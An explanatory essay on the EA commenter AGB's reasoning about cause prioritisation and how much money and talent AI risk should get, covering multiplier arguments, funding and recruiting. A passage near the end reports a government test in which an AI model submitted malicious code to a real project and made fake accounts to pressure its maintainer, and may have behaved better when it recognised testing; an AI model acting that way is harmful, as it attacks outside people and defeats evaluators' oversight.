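# AGB on how much weight AI risk deserves within effective altruism

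## AGB and the dispute over AI risk in effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members give to charities, choose jobs they expect to be useful, and argue about both, mostly on the public Effective Altruism Forum. Many of these arguments are about cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming and AI risk, to decide where money and work should go. AGB is the handle of a long-standing commenter on the forum who works in finance and gives away a large share of their income.

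AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. How it compares with malaria depends partly on how much weight people who do not yet exist should get. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and it doesn't require counting future people equally with present people. If each of the next twelve generations is as large as ours and each person in them counts for a tenth as much as someone alive now, together they count for 1.2 times as much as everyone alive, and any later generations add to that. A catastrophe that prevents those lives then looks far worse than the deaths it causes directly. Someone who rejects longtermism can still worry about AI, since a disaster that killed eight billion living people would be terrible on any view, but the case for putting AI ahead of everything else is much weaker.

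### AGB as a writer and donor

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. AGB has done this as a trader and described the experience in *10 years of Earning to Give* (2023). They kept to the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate part of one's income, while their household spending rose gradually. By the end of 2024 the post was the second most upvoted in the forum's history, although AGB has written only a handful of posts and about 260 comments.

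The money has gone mostly to established organisations, including GiveWell, which looks for charities that save or improve lives cheaply, and the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. Some went to groups that build the movement. When a forum reader asked in December 2024 which donations had turned out best in expectation, AGB picked two from the movement's early years: a 2014 gift to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, and a 2015 gift to Charity Science, which later grew into an organisation that helps people found new charities. Both recipients were small, and AGB recalled supplying more than 15% of their budgets. AGB also estimated spending about 50 hours a year on deciding where to give, roughly half on individual opportunities and half on checking whether anything behind their choice of causes has changed, such as a big new funder moving into an area.

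AGB is a donor who takes cause prioritisation seriously and revisits it. They are also comfortable with probability, and tend to get impatient when people use a technical term in place of an estimate. One example comes from a forum thread on how unequally people perform at work. AGB kept encountering this argument: performance is the product of several factors, so it follows a log-normal distribution; log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are relatively common; so the top 1% of people must produce a large share of the total, and the movement should work hard to attract them.

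AGB simulated 10,000 draws from several log-normal distributions to see how much of the total the top 1% contributed. The top 1% contributed 9.5% when the logarithm of performance had a variance of 1, 2.22% when the variance was 0.1, and 1.28%, barely more than an equal share, when it was 0.01. For the positive half of a normal distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, the figure was about 3.5%. All the log-normal distributions were heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense, but a recruiter could not learn from that term how much the best people mattered. AGB advised asking how heavy the tail is, and added that if it were up to them they would drop the term altogether.

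There is no known comment in which AGB argues directly about AI risk, though one may well exist among roughly 260 comments. What AGB has written about comparing causes is general and appears in threads about other subjects. The November 2023 post is about money and motivation, and the December 2024 answers are about donating. In another post, AGB attacks what they call multiplier arguments, which hold that even a small chance of one cause being over 100 times better is enough reason to switch to it. AGB has also written replies on whether to start a charity that will probably fail, whether to recruit people or work on a problem oneself, and whether people who fund global health should worry about side effects on farmed animals. Readers can apply all of this to AI, but AGB may not agree with how they do so.

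### How AI risk became a point of dispute

The dispute over AI was already public in 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews attended EA Global, the movement's conference, in San Francisco and wrote that he left worried, largely because of how people there treated AI risk. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015) groups his objections under three charges: that computer scientists had persuaded each other that the best way to save the world was computer science research, that such research might bring the danger closer, and that the case for it resembled Pascal's mugging. In this puzzle, a stranger promises an astronomically large reward in return for a small payment. However implausible the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to give paying a favourable expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability), so a person who decides by expected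 value alone will hand over the money.

In Matthews's version, a supporter of AI safety work would have to know whether its chance of success was nearer 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰, which nobody could know. The reply was that he had given reasons for uncertainty but none for numbers that small. On this view, someone who is simply unsure whether advanced AI is possible, or whether it would be dangerous, should guess much closer to 50%. The reply also used a comparison from Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference. A volunteer on a US presidential campaign has perhaps a one in 100,000 to one in 10 million chance of swinging the result, yet nobody dismisses campaigning as a mugging.

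The comparison shows that acting on a small probability isn't ridiculous, but I don't think it shows more than that. Campaigners can estimate their chances from vote totals and past margins, while people working on AI safety in 2015 had very little data like that.

One commenter wrote that, to escape the mugging, supporters needed to show that AI was likely to go from human level to something far more powerful, that this would probably be bad, and that people now had a credible chance of changing the outcome. The post's author answered the first point by citing machines that already beat people at chess and other tasks, but admitted that the last was harder. Research groups had made some theoretical discoveries, attracted millions in donations and met government officials, but nobody had yet shown a path to safe AI.

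Other commenters were more concerned with how members behaved than with the probabilities. One, who had missed the conference, complained that members increasingly marginalised global poverty. In their account, people emphasised poverty to recruit newcomers, whom they could then steer towards extinction risks or building the movement. This commenter leaned towards causes with measurable results but said they respected other causes.

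Over the following years, effective altruism shifted towards AI. In September 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), explained publicly why he had come to take AI risk more seriously. In a 2020 question thread, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, recalled a strong feaeling among longtermists during this period that AI was by far the most urgent problem, and that it might arrive so soon that a student starting a doctorate in machine learning would graduate too late to help. He thought something had gone wrong in how people reached these beliefs, though he was not sure what. Max Daniel, another forum member, replied that most of this did not match his experience, but that he too had seen a fair amount of unhealthy deference to other people's opinions.

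Garfinkel's position fell between those of the believers and the sceptics. He was no longer convinced by the best-known argument for AI risk, which Nick Bostrom made in *Superintelligence*, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at between 0.1% and 1%. He still thought that was more than enough to justify a lot of work.

### The three positions

People who want most of the effort to go to AI usually start from longtermism. *Longtermists should work on AI* argues that anyone who thinks most moral value lies in the future, and wants to have the most impact, should strongly consider a career working on AI or on something that influences its development. The stated confidence is above 75%, and the main doubt is whether engineered pandemics might be as bad as AI.

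A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* also defends prioritizing AI risk, on the grounds that the movement is small. The commenter was responding to a survey in which 76% of experts thought current methods unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The commenter points out that many of those experts could still put the chance at 10% or more, which would be plenty. But "unlikely" also covers 1%, so the survey does not show whether they do. The argument from size does not depend on the survey. A movement with a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year cannot work on everything, and the commenter thinks it reasonable to stake those resources on a problem that nobody else is working on effectively. If the movement were bigger, the commenter would like it to hedge more. An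 opponent could accept the argument about size and still deny that AI is the neglected problem, or that money spent on it achieves much.

Members on the other side want global health and animal welfare back at the centre. Yarrow, in *Yarrow's Quick takes*, writes that the preoccupation with AGI has "gotten completely out of hand" and has left them alienated from a community they remember fondly from about 2015 to 2018. Yarrow disagrees with predictions that AGI is near, so the dispute is partly factual. Another member makes a milder case for a shift in focus. They do not want to abandon longtermism, but they think nobody can estimate the relevant probabilities well and that people working on such risks get too little feedback to know whether they are helping.

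In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, writes that some people expect effective altruism to fade away as a separate AI safety movement grows, while others want it to concentrate on its classic causes. He proposes a third course, in which the movement takes on the task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well and defines that task much more broadly than AI safety has. His examples include the welfare of AI systems, the character that developers give them, their power to persuade people and disrupt public knowledge, and the concentration of power among a few people.

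MacAskill's compromise offers more to a researcher who cares about AI but not about technical safety than to a donor who buys bed nets, because the new areas at the top of his list all come from AI. Yarrow counts MacAskill and 80,000 Hours among those who have turned almost exclusively to AGI. One sympathetic reader of the proposal worried instead that MacAskill was judging the movement too much by its intellectual novelty, when much useful work is not novel.

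### AGB's complaint about pressure

AGB's clearest public statement about their own place in the movement came in December 2024, when a forum reader asked how EA could do better by people who earn to give. AGB called the relationship "weird". They wrote that people in the movement were mostly nice about their donations, and that EA's defenders cited donations like theirs when outsiders criticised it. AGB thought this was largely fair, since they would probably have given much less without EA. But AGB also wrote that some of the same people and groups had spent several years trying to get them to stop earning to give, or at least to stop donating to GiveWell charities.

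This had hurt their motivation, and they had dealt with it mainly by talking to those people less. They objected to people publicly praising life choices while privately thinking them dumb. They did not ask anyone to stop raising questions that might upset someone's life choices, which they saw as central to the whole project. They understood the incentive to praise donors, who have money that many people in the movement are looking for, "but silence is also an option". They suggested that people who give, or who promote giving, support each other more and look to the wider movement less.

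AGB does not say that AI was the reason for this, and does not name the people or groups involved. A reader might connect it to AI because GiveWell's charities work on global health and much of the movement had turned to other causes. But someone might press a trader to quit because they want that person's skills for a charity of any kind, or object to GiveWell donations because they prefer animal welfare, movement building, or AI safety.

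## How strong the case for putting AI risk first is

AGB wrote *Multiplier Arguments are often flawed* during the Effective Altruism Forum's October 2024 debate week on whether extra money should go to animal welfare or global health. AGB thought the week's posts were missing many of the stronger arguments for global health, and quickly wrote up the one they felt best qualified to make, which was about the maths. Most of the post concerns animals, but AGB names longtermism as the other cause that people defend with multiplier arguments, and the usual case for putting AI first starts from longtermism.

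### The multiplier argument

Suppose a donor supports intervention A, perhaps malaria nets, and someone wants them to switch to intervention B. Under assumptions that are odd but not obviously crazy, B is more than 100 times as good as A. Even if B is worthless when those assumptions are false, a 1% chance that they are true makes B better than A in expectation. The donor should therefore switch unless they think the assumptions have less than a 1% chance of being true, or that B does harm if the assumptions are false.

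Few people can honestly claim 99% confidence about something as murky as the value of the far future, so a donor who accepts this way of reasoning will find it hard to stay with A. AGB's counterexample shows what is wrong with it. Two interventions each do either 1 or 1,000 units of good per dollar, with equal probability and independently of each other. That gives four combinations, each with a 25% chance:

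| | Value of A | Value of B | B divided by A | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B high | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 |
| A high | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | −999 |
| Both high | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 500.5 | 500.5 | 250.5 | 0 |

A and B are the same gamble, so the donor gains nothing by switching from A to B. Yet the multiplier argument implies that the donor should obviously switch, because B has a 25% chance of being 1,000 times better than A and never does harm.

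The mistake is to average the ratio. E(B/A), the expected number of times better B is, comes to 250.5, but the number that matters is E(B − A), the extra good a donor should expect from switching, which is zero. The average ratio is high because a win for B raises the ratio to 1,000, while a loss of the same size only lowers it to just above zero.

The distortion grows with uncertainty. If the possible values were 1 and 10, the average ratio would be about 3, and with 1 and 100 it would be about 25.5, but the expected gain from switching would still be zero in both cases. AGB calls multiplier arguments "incredibly biased in favour of switching", and the bias is worst for questions like AI risk, where reasonable people's estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

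A donor who had started with B could use the same argument to switch to A, and then use it again to switch back. Philosophers call this the two envelopes problem. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random without opening it. If yours holds X, the other seems equally likely to hold 2X or half of X, which makes it worth 1.25X on average, so you should swap. By the same reasoning, you should then swap back.

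Suppose the envelopes hold £10 and £20. If you have the £10, you gain £10 by swapping, and if you have the £20, you lose £10, so on average you gain nothing. The calculation treated X as a single amount, but it was £10 in one case and £20 in the other.

AGB returned to this point in a later comment, responding to a claim that insect suffering was in expectation 5,000 times more important than human suffering. The claim assumed a 50% chance that insect suffering was 10,000 times as important and a 50% chance that it was 0.0001 times as important. AGB pointed out that swapping humans and insects would give the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

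### When the argument works

Multiplier arguments work when A has the same value in every scenario, because "100 times A" then always means the same amount of good. AGB accepts this and thinks A's value is close enough to constant for many comparisons, especially those within a single worldview. The arguments become unreliable when A's value varies a lot. A then tends to be worth most in the scenarios where it beats B, so a donor who looks only at B's good scenarios will miss what they would lose by switching.

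AGB thinks this happens when people compare global health with animal welfare. Many posts that week relied on work by the research group Rethink Priorities, which had concluded that a chicken's experiences are roughly as valuable as a human's. That work assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. A utilitarian judges actions by how much total welfare they produce, and AGB wrote that they are not a utilitarian, "let alone a hedonistic utilitarian". AGB is unsure whether the people whose lives they try to save experience more pleasure than suffering. They are much surer that these people want to live, and that desire is much of AGB's reason for saving them.

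AGB turned this into a toy comparison in which hedonism has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, global health is worth 1 and animal welfare 500; if it is false, global health is worth 1,000 and animal welfare 1. Global health is worth more on average, even though there is a 50% chance that animal welfare is worth 500 times as much. AGB said that their real probabilities and values were much messier, and that this point alone did not defeat the case for animal welfare. They advised people to draw up a table of such values under each moral theory they find credible.

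One reader replied that for other people the same exercise might favour animals. AGB agreed that the maths could favour either cause, but said that in practice people use global health as the base far more often than animal welfare, so correcting the error would mostly help global health.

### Which pattern fits AI risk

The table below applies the figures from AGB's animal example to AI. AGB has not published such a table, and nobody has measured any of these values.

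| | AI work | Global health, varying | Global health, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half of cases | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Other half | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Average | 250.5 | 500.5 | 1 |

If global health work varies in value between scenarios, it comes out ahead of AI work by 500.5 to 250.5. If it is worth 1 in every scenario, AI work comes out ahead by 250.5 to 1. The result therefore depends on whether a bed net could really be worth 1,000 times more in one scenario than in another.

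Most of the uncertainty about AI concerns when AGI will arrive, whether anyone will be able to control it, and whether safety research helps. The answers have little effect on what it costs to protect a child from malaria this year. A bed net does roughly the same good whether AI turns out to be dangerous or harmless, and multiplier arguments are valid under that condition.

AI could make global health work less valuable, though. If AI kills everyone in 2036, a child whose life a bed net saves today gets ten more years instead of perhaps sixty. If AI helps eliminate malaria, the nets soon stop mattering. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* disputes the general idea that an AI revolution would make work on other causes pointless. For example, even if AI designed a cure for a disease, politics or a shortage of factories could keep it from patients for years.

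But even if AI does undercut global health, that doesn't produce the result in AGB's example. If global health is worth 0.1 in the cases where AI work matters and 1 in the others, it averages 0.55, while AI work still averages 250.5. For global health to have the higher average, it would have to be worth far more than usual in some cases, and being worth less in others only lowers its average.

Moral uncertainty is harder to deal with. On a simple version of longtermism, saving a child is worth the same as on any other view, but the lives of future people add to what is at stake in AI, so AI work easily beats global health. But some people are torn between two quite different moralities. On one, what matters is the total welfare of everyone who will ever live, and saving a single child hardly affects it. On the other, what matters most is our duty to people who exist now and want to go on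 living, so few things are more important than saving that child.

The two envelopes problem arises again here because there is no agreed exchange rate between the two moralities. With the varying figures in the table, someone who gives a saved life the same value on both moralities will find AI work about 250 times better than global health on average, while someone who gives AI work the same value on both will find global health about 500 times better.

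AGB's reason for valuing global health more if hedonism is false applies only partly to AI. The people alive today whom an AI catastrophe would kill also want to live. If wanting to live makes bed nets more valuable, it also makes preventing the catastrophe more valuable, so the value of AI work would not stay at 1 while that of global health rose to 1,000. A commenter on AGB's post made a similar objection about animals, arguing that chickens probably have desires and preferences too, so helping them could still matter a lot if hedonism were false.

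The table that favours global health is a reasonable fit for someone who cares about AI risk only for the sake of people who do not exist yet, but a poor fit for someone who thinks AI might kill them and their friends.

### The reply from people who put AI first

Someone who puts AI first can accept AGB's method and put larger numbers in the table. With the varying values for global health, AI work comes out ahead if it is worth more than 1,000 in the better of its two equally likely cases. Longtermists think a catastrophe that prevents trillions of future lives is bad enough to justify such a value, and that no other cause has comparable stakes.

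At lower odds the stakes have to be much larger. Suppose AI work has a 1% chance of mattering and is otherwise worthless. If global health is always worth 1, AI work has to be worth more than 100 when it matters. If global health is worth 1 in that 1% of cases and 1,000 in the other 99%, AI work has to be worth more than about 99,000. A longtermist may say that the future is large enough to meet even that threshold. But if the stakes can grow without limit, they can outweigh any rival at almost any probability, which opens the case for AI to the Pascal's mugging objection that Dylan Matthews raised in 2015.

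80,000 Hours acknowledged that prioritising AI risk was a bet that might fail, but defended it as right "ex ante and in expectation", meaning given what people could know beforehand. AGB does not object to expected-value reasoning itself. Such a bet can be right in expectation, provided the calculation includes what other causes would have achieved in the scenarios where they do best.

*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* has a more modest aim. Its principle is that people should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction, or of humans losing power over their future. If there is even a 1% chance that within a decade we develop technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive, the risk counts as credible and warrants urgent research and precautions.

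Despite its 1% figure, this argument does not compare AI with malaria or any other cause, so AGB's objection to multiplier arguments does not apply to it. Without such a comparison, it also cannot show that AI should come first. A city with a 1% chance of a serious earthquake in the next decade should probably have strict building codes, but that doesn't mean it should close its hospitals to pay for them.

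One reader of that argument replied that current progress was not heading towards AGI, so it was poor evidence that AGI would arrive soon. The reader also said that major AI companies took the risk very seriously, so it was not neglected. The second point seems weak to me, because those companies are building the systems that pose the risk and have commercial reasons to keep going.

A similar exchange began when a commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* treated a 10% chance of AGI as plenty. Someone replied that this depended on how likely AI was to arrive later, how likely other catastrophes were each year, and how much lasting damage they would do. A person who expects AI either quite soon or very late, and who is pessimistic about nuclear war, might reasonably work on nuclear war first. The reply follows AGB's advice to look at the scenarios in which the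 alternative is most valuable, even though both people could be longtermists.

### High estimates of the risk

Many people who put AI first don't need a multiplier argument, because they think the risk is high. A 2019 forum thread, *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?*, opened with the complaint that top safety researchers now expected AI to be safe by default. One of the researchers replied that their 90% estimate still left a 10% chance of catastrophe, "which is worth reducing". They called the 10% very non-robust and warned that the published conversations behind the complaint came from a project that had looked for people with optimistic views.

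If the 10% is right and the catastrophe would kill everyone, the expected death toll among people alive today is about 800 million. Work that cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and a donor could compare that with the number of lives the same money would save through bed nets. AGB's criticism does not affect this calculation, which compares amounts of good directly and leaves out future generations. The calculation can still fail if the 10% is far too high, or if nobody knows how to achieve that reduction in risk. AGB also discounts estimates that rest on weak evidence, and the evidence for this one was weak in 2019.

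A year earlier, Garfinkel's *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* had examined the published arguments and found them weaker than many people in the movement assumed. Garfinkel expected AI to change the world enormously, but thought this did not show that anyone could steer the change. He argued that an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could probably have done little that would still matter today.

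Much of the writing on AI accidents relied on thought experiments, such as a machine that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. Garfinkel found it hard to connect these with the way researchers train AI. With nuclear war, he said, people could at least point to near misses and would struggle to be 99% sure that humanity would recover, so working on it has some minimum value. He saw no such minimum for work on AI. He nevertheless thought that AI was possibly the most promising area, partly because he believed fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on its long-term risks.

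One commenter replied that the comparison with industrialisation left out the main worry, since nobody in 1780 had to fear that a steam engine accident would kill everyone. That is a good reason to take AI more seriously than steam engines, but it isn't evidence of how likely an AI accident on that scale is.

These older comments predate much of the recent progress in AI. The 2019 complaint was that deep learning was a set of brittle tricks and that advanced AI was probably decades away. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 this was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers,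 and that the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's tasks are mostly about software, but it is now much harder to argue that advanced AI is too distant to worry about.

The evidence for AI risk also goes beyond thought experiments about paperclips. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test the institute ran that July. During the test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were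 being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

Both reports are reasons to raise a very low estimate of the probability of catastrophe, although neither gives a probability and an attack on one software project is far less severe than extinction. Someone who moves from 1% to 10% because of them needs a multiplier argument less, so AGB's objection matters less to their case for putting AI risk first.

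## How much money and talent should go to AI risk

In 2018 AI received a small part of effective altruism's money, about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants by Garfinkel's estimate. In surveys, most members did not name it as the top priority. It was more prominent in career advice, and quite a few people were changing jobs to work on it. Garfinkel wanted the amount of money and talent going to AI to depend on the strength of the arguments, but he saw other influences too. AI is fun to talk about, and interest in it had become part of the community's culture. He suggested watching for "justification drift", where people stay just as interested in AI while their reasons for it change. He had noticed some of this in himself, having worried first about accidents and later more about war between great powers.

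In a review of 2023, Open Philanthropy reported giving more than $750 million a year, nearly double the level of two years earlier, and expanding its work on global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. A 5% share of that $750 million would have been about $37.5 million for AI, but AI's share was probably larger after the expansion.

Part of the reason for the expansion was financial. The funder's available assets had fallen by half and then recovered half of the loss. With less money, it raised its bar, the minimum good it expects per dollar. It thought this should hurt global health more, because grants there were mostly close to the bar, while grants on catastrophic risks varied more. Suppose ten health grants each do between 10 and 12 units of good per dollar, and ten grants on catastrophic risks are spread evenly from 10 to 100. Raising the bar from 10 to 13 rules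 out all the health grants but only one of the others.

If the funder became richer and lowered its bar again, it would resume the health grants. AI's share can therefore rise or fall without anyone changing their mind about AI. But the argument depends on the spread being real. Estimates for work on catastrophic risks are much less certain than those for bed nets, and errors alone would make some grants look excellent.

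Donors who want AI to get more money also have to consider how the largest funder will respond. Around the start of 2023, one project was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy when the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, gave the project $200,000. Open Philanthropy then offered enough to cover the project's lower budget, minus the $200,000. Someone involved complained that this freed $200,000 for Open Philanthropy's other priorities and added nothing to the smaller fund's. A commenter who had recommended grants for the smaller fund described a fairer rule, under which each funder pays half of what it thinks the project should get in total. If one favours $100,000 and the other $300,000, the project receives $200,000.

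### Recruiting people whose priorities may change

The movement also has to decide what to recruit people for. In the 2019 thread *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?*, staff replied that only two of the organisation's nine priority career paths were directly about AI safety, and one staff member expected AI to take up less of its content over the next few years. But Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced that the organisation would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and it did not have enough staff to cover AI well alongside everything else.

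Rockwell, a commenter, would have preferred a separate organisation for AI, because nobody could quickly replace a general careers service built over thirteen years. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that its resources were its staff and website, and that its next efforts would do the most good if they went towards AI. Another commenter, zdgroff, works on AI full-time but still thought central organisations should not commit entirely to one cause. They cited a survey in which about 30% of members said they would not have got involved without the movement's focus on their top cause.

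AGB had considered a related question in an earlier thread, about whether to recruit people or work on a cause oneself. Matt Wage had argued that because the movement was growing exponentially, it was very important to recruit people soon. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years after Wage's essay, pointed out that growth had slowed from over 50% a year around 2010 to about 10% in 2018–2020. People also find it much easier to recruit their best friends than anyone else, so their later recruiting efforts achieve less. The paper also objected that recruits tend not to follow when the movement's leaders change their priorities.

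AGB replied that this last point was a reason to recruit more. Suppose that in 2015 you can either work on cause P for a year or spend the year recruiting, which produces two years of work by people as able as you. By 2020 you have moved to cause Q, which you think is ten times better, but only 25% of your recruits have moved with you. Q therefore gets six months of work from them. Although that is less than the year you gave up, it is worth five years of work on P, so recruiting did five times as much good as working on P yourself.

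This ignores the recruits who stayed behind. They did another year and a half on P, which brings the total to 6.5. Even without them, you break even if 5% of your recruits follow you, because 5% of two years, multiplied by ten, is one year. The necessary share rises quickly if the new cause is only a little better:

| How much better Q is than P | Share of recruits who must follow |
|---|---|
| 20 times | 2.5% |
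| 10 times | 5% |
| 5 times | 10% |
| 2 times | 25% |

The post's author said this had changed their view a lot, but they still concluded that recruitment was "a pretty bad way to deal with uncertainty". In their experience, recruits' views changed only a little, and recruiters became more fixed in their ideas and had less time to think. AGB had asked for rough numbers, and the author didn't give any, although the disagreement depends on them. In AGB's example, recruiting still does twice as much good as direct work if 10% of recruits follow.

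Recruiting can be worthwhile even if the change of priorities is a mistake. If Q is actually only a tenth as good as P, the 25% who followed you to Q contribute the equivalent of 0.05 years of work on P, and those who stayed contribute 1.5 years. That total of 1.55 years is still more than one year of your own work. A member who thinks the turn to AI was a mistake should therefore be glad that so many recruits refused to follow.

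The example is less helpful to someone who already believes that AI is ten times better than other causes. They can work on AI now, which is worth ten years on P, while general recruiting is worth only 6.5. They can also recruit people specifically for AI, which is worth 20 if it too produces two years of work, all on AI.

80,000 Hours has made roughly this last bet. If a narrower message loses 30% of recruits, as the survey figure suggests, two years of work fall to 1.4. About 36% of that work would then have to be on AI to match the six months of AI work that a broad message produced in AGB's example. That doesn't look difficult for an organisation that advertises AI careers. The loss may also be smaller than 30%, since some survey respondents presumably have AI as their top cause.

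It is harder to know what happens if priorities change again. AGB thought recruiting was most valuable when ideas about doing good were improving quickly, and less valuable for people who "have it all figured out". MacAskill has already proposed one change, which is to look beyond AI safety to problems such as AI welfare. People who joined because of a technical safety problem may be no more willing to switch causes than people who joined because of malaria. But if AGI arrives by 2030, a student recruited today may have only a few useful years before then, and a later change of priorities would come too late to matter much.

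### What a person's work is worth in donations

People who earn to give also need to know how much they would have to donate to make up for not working on a problem directly. In December 2024 a forum reader asked AGB how much more a charity's new hire was worth than the best candidate it rejected, measured in annual donations. The reader quoted two other people's guesses. One was under $10,000 for many junior roles and perhaps over $50,000 for more senior ones. The other was about $1 million for an additional charity founder.

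AGB's rule was to value talent at the lower of what it costs to attract and what it is worth. Clean water is worth thousands of dollars a year to AGB, but they would refuse to pay $1,000 for a year's supply because they can get it for far less. AGB doubted that a hire's value by this rule would exceed the low six figures at an organisation that would raise salaries if it had the money. They allowed for exceptions, such as senior leaders with a rare mix of skills.

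Suppose a good researcher would be worth $500,000 a year to an AI safety group, and the group could attract one by raising its salary offer by $80,000. AGB's rule is to use the $80,000 figure, so a programmer who can donate $150,000 a year would do more good by keeping their job and paying for the raise than by becoming the researcher. But if the group also has to give the same raise to five researchers it already employs, the new hire costs an extra $480,000, and the programmer should probably apply.

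Employers can easily underestimate what higher pay would achieve, because they never see the people who didn't apply. AGB thought low pay deters people more often than they admit, since it is "very low-status" in the movement to say that you would do more useful work if it paid better. An AI safety group may therefore conclude that talent is scarce when the problem is that its salaries are too low.

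The rule changes once an organisation pays so much that people would disapprove of a further raise. AGB suggested that Open Philanthropy might be in this position. Such an organisation can't attract more talent by offering more money, so the cost of attracting someone becomes practically infinite and the lower figure is what the person is worth. Someone unusually good at choosing AI grants might then do far more good by taking such a job than by donating.

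AGB did not think everyone in the movement should do direct work. They were asked whether the median member should, early in their career, consider earning to give, or at least taking a job outside the movement while donating significantly. AGB leaned towards yes for the typical person who fills in the movement's survey. For students and early-career people who attended EA Global in 2024, they guessed about 35%, because the conference selects people with skills that important causes can use directly. AGB had also seen people leave the movement after failing to get an "impactful" job straight out of university. A campaign that sends many people towards a few AI safety jobs could lose some of them in the same way.

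### Dividing money between goals

A donor who cares about both AI and global health could look for a project that serves both, or give to a specialist in each. AGB discussed the same kind of choice in a thread about people and farmed animals. One member had urged people at GiveWell and at Ambitious Impact, which helps people found charities, to support only projects that were still beneficial in the near term once their effects on farmed animals were counted. AGB thought that giving $100 to a charity that was worse for people but better for animals would usually achieve less for both than giving $90 to the best charity for people and $10 to the best one for animals.

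Suppose that, per dollar, the best human charity does 10 units of good for people, the best animal charity does 100 units for animals, and a compromise charity does 8 for people and 5 for animals.

| | Good for people | Good for animals |
|---|---|---|
| $100 to the compromise | 800 | 500 |
| $90 and $10 to the specialists | 900 | 1,000 |

The compromise is 80% as good as the best charity for people and 5% as good as the best one for animals. Because those percentages add up to less than 100%, a donor could do more for both people and animals by splitting the money between the two specialists. No split could do that if the total were over 100%, and AGB allowed for such cases, where the compromise is almost as good for people as the best charity or has an enormous effect on animals. The same test works for AI. A project that uses AI to diagnose malaria may be good for health but do very little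 to prevent a catastrophe, and a donor with both aims would probably do better by splitting the money between bed nets and an AI safety group.

In the same thread, AGB described two reasonable ways to choose. You can pick something that seems clearly good, such as saving lives, ending factory farming or saving the world, and pursue it without "tying yourself into knots about side-effects". If one side effect really worries you, you can make addressing it a second goal and divide your resources between the two. AGB warned that someone who insists on having no plausible chance of causing significant harm will end up doing nothing.

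This advice doesn't help much with the common worry that AI safety research might bring dangerous AI closer. A bed net still saves a child even if it has bad effects on chickens, and the donor can help chickens separately. Safety research that speeds up dangerous AI may fail at its main purpose, so the donor has to work out whether it helps at all.

People who put AI first also object more generally to dividing resources. The post that urged longtermists to work on AI accepts dividing them when causes are comparable, or when each extra dollar or worker achieves less than the one before. But its author thinks that no other cause has comparable stakes, and that AI stays well ahead of the next priority even with diminishing returns. In the comments, the author defended having 95% of longtermists work on AI. One reply was that someone very well suited to preventing nuclear war might reduce extinction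 risk more by doing that.

If each doubling of the resources spent on a problem produces the same amount of progress, the best shares are proportional to how much good a doubling does in each area. If a doubling for AI does nine times as much good as a doubling for global health, AI should get 90% of the resources split between them. A share of 95% requires AI to be 19 times as important as everything else combined, which many longtermists would accept but most other people would not.

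That calculation is for the movement as a whole. A small donor hardly changes the totals, so if AI has less than its best share, a donor who wants only to do the most good overall should give everything to AI. AGB's example of splitting $100 into $90 and $10 shows only that dividing the money is better than giving it to a compromise charity. Giving all $100 to one specialist charity might be better still. Which is better depends on whether the donor can say how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other. A donor who can't say this can't know that AI is far ahead, so dividing the money is a sensible way to make progress on both goals.

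## Whether AI safety grants can be judged by results

A donor who has settled on AI safety still has to choose between projects, many of which are new and will probably fail. AGB discussed such projects, though not specifically in AI, in a comment under Cotton-Barratt's *Forget replaceability?* (2021). One worry in that thread was that a new charity can do harm just by attracting donations that would otherwise have gone somewhere better.

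### Projects that can stop

Suppose a new charity has a 40% chance of being twice as good as what donors could otherwise fund and a 60% chance of doing nothing, so that a dollar given to it does, on average, 0.8 times as much good as a dollar given elsewhere. AGB would very likely still want it started, "naive 0.8x EV be damned", provided the founders can tell when it is doing nothing and then stop.

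A project that fails and stops early uses much less money than a successful one can. AGB didn't put figures on this, so these are only illustrative. If a trial costs 1 unit of money, a success uses 10 more, and the founders stop when the project fails, donors spend an average of 5, which is 1 for the trial plus 40% of 10. They have a 40% chance of spending 11 at double the usual value, so they can expect 8.8 units of good on average, compared with 5 from spending the same money elsewhere.

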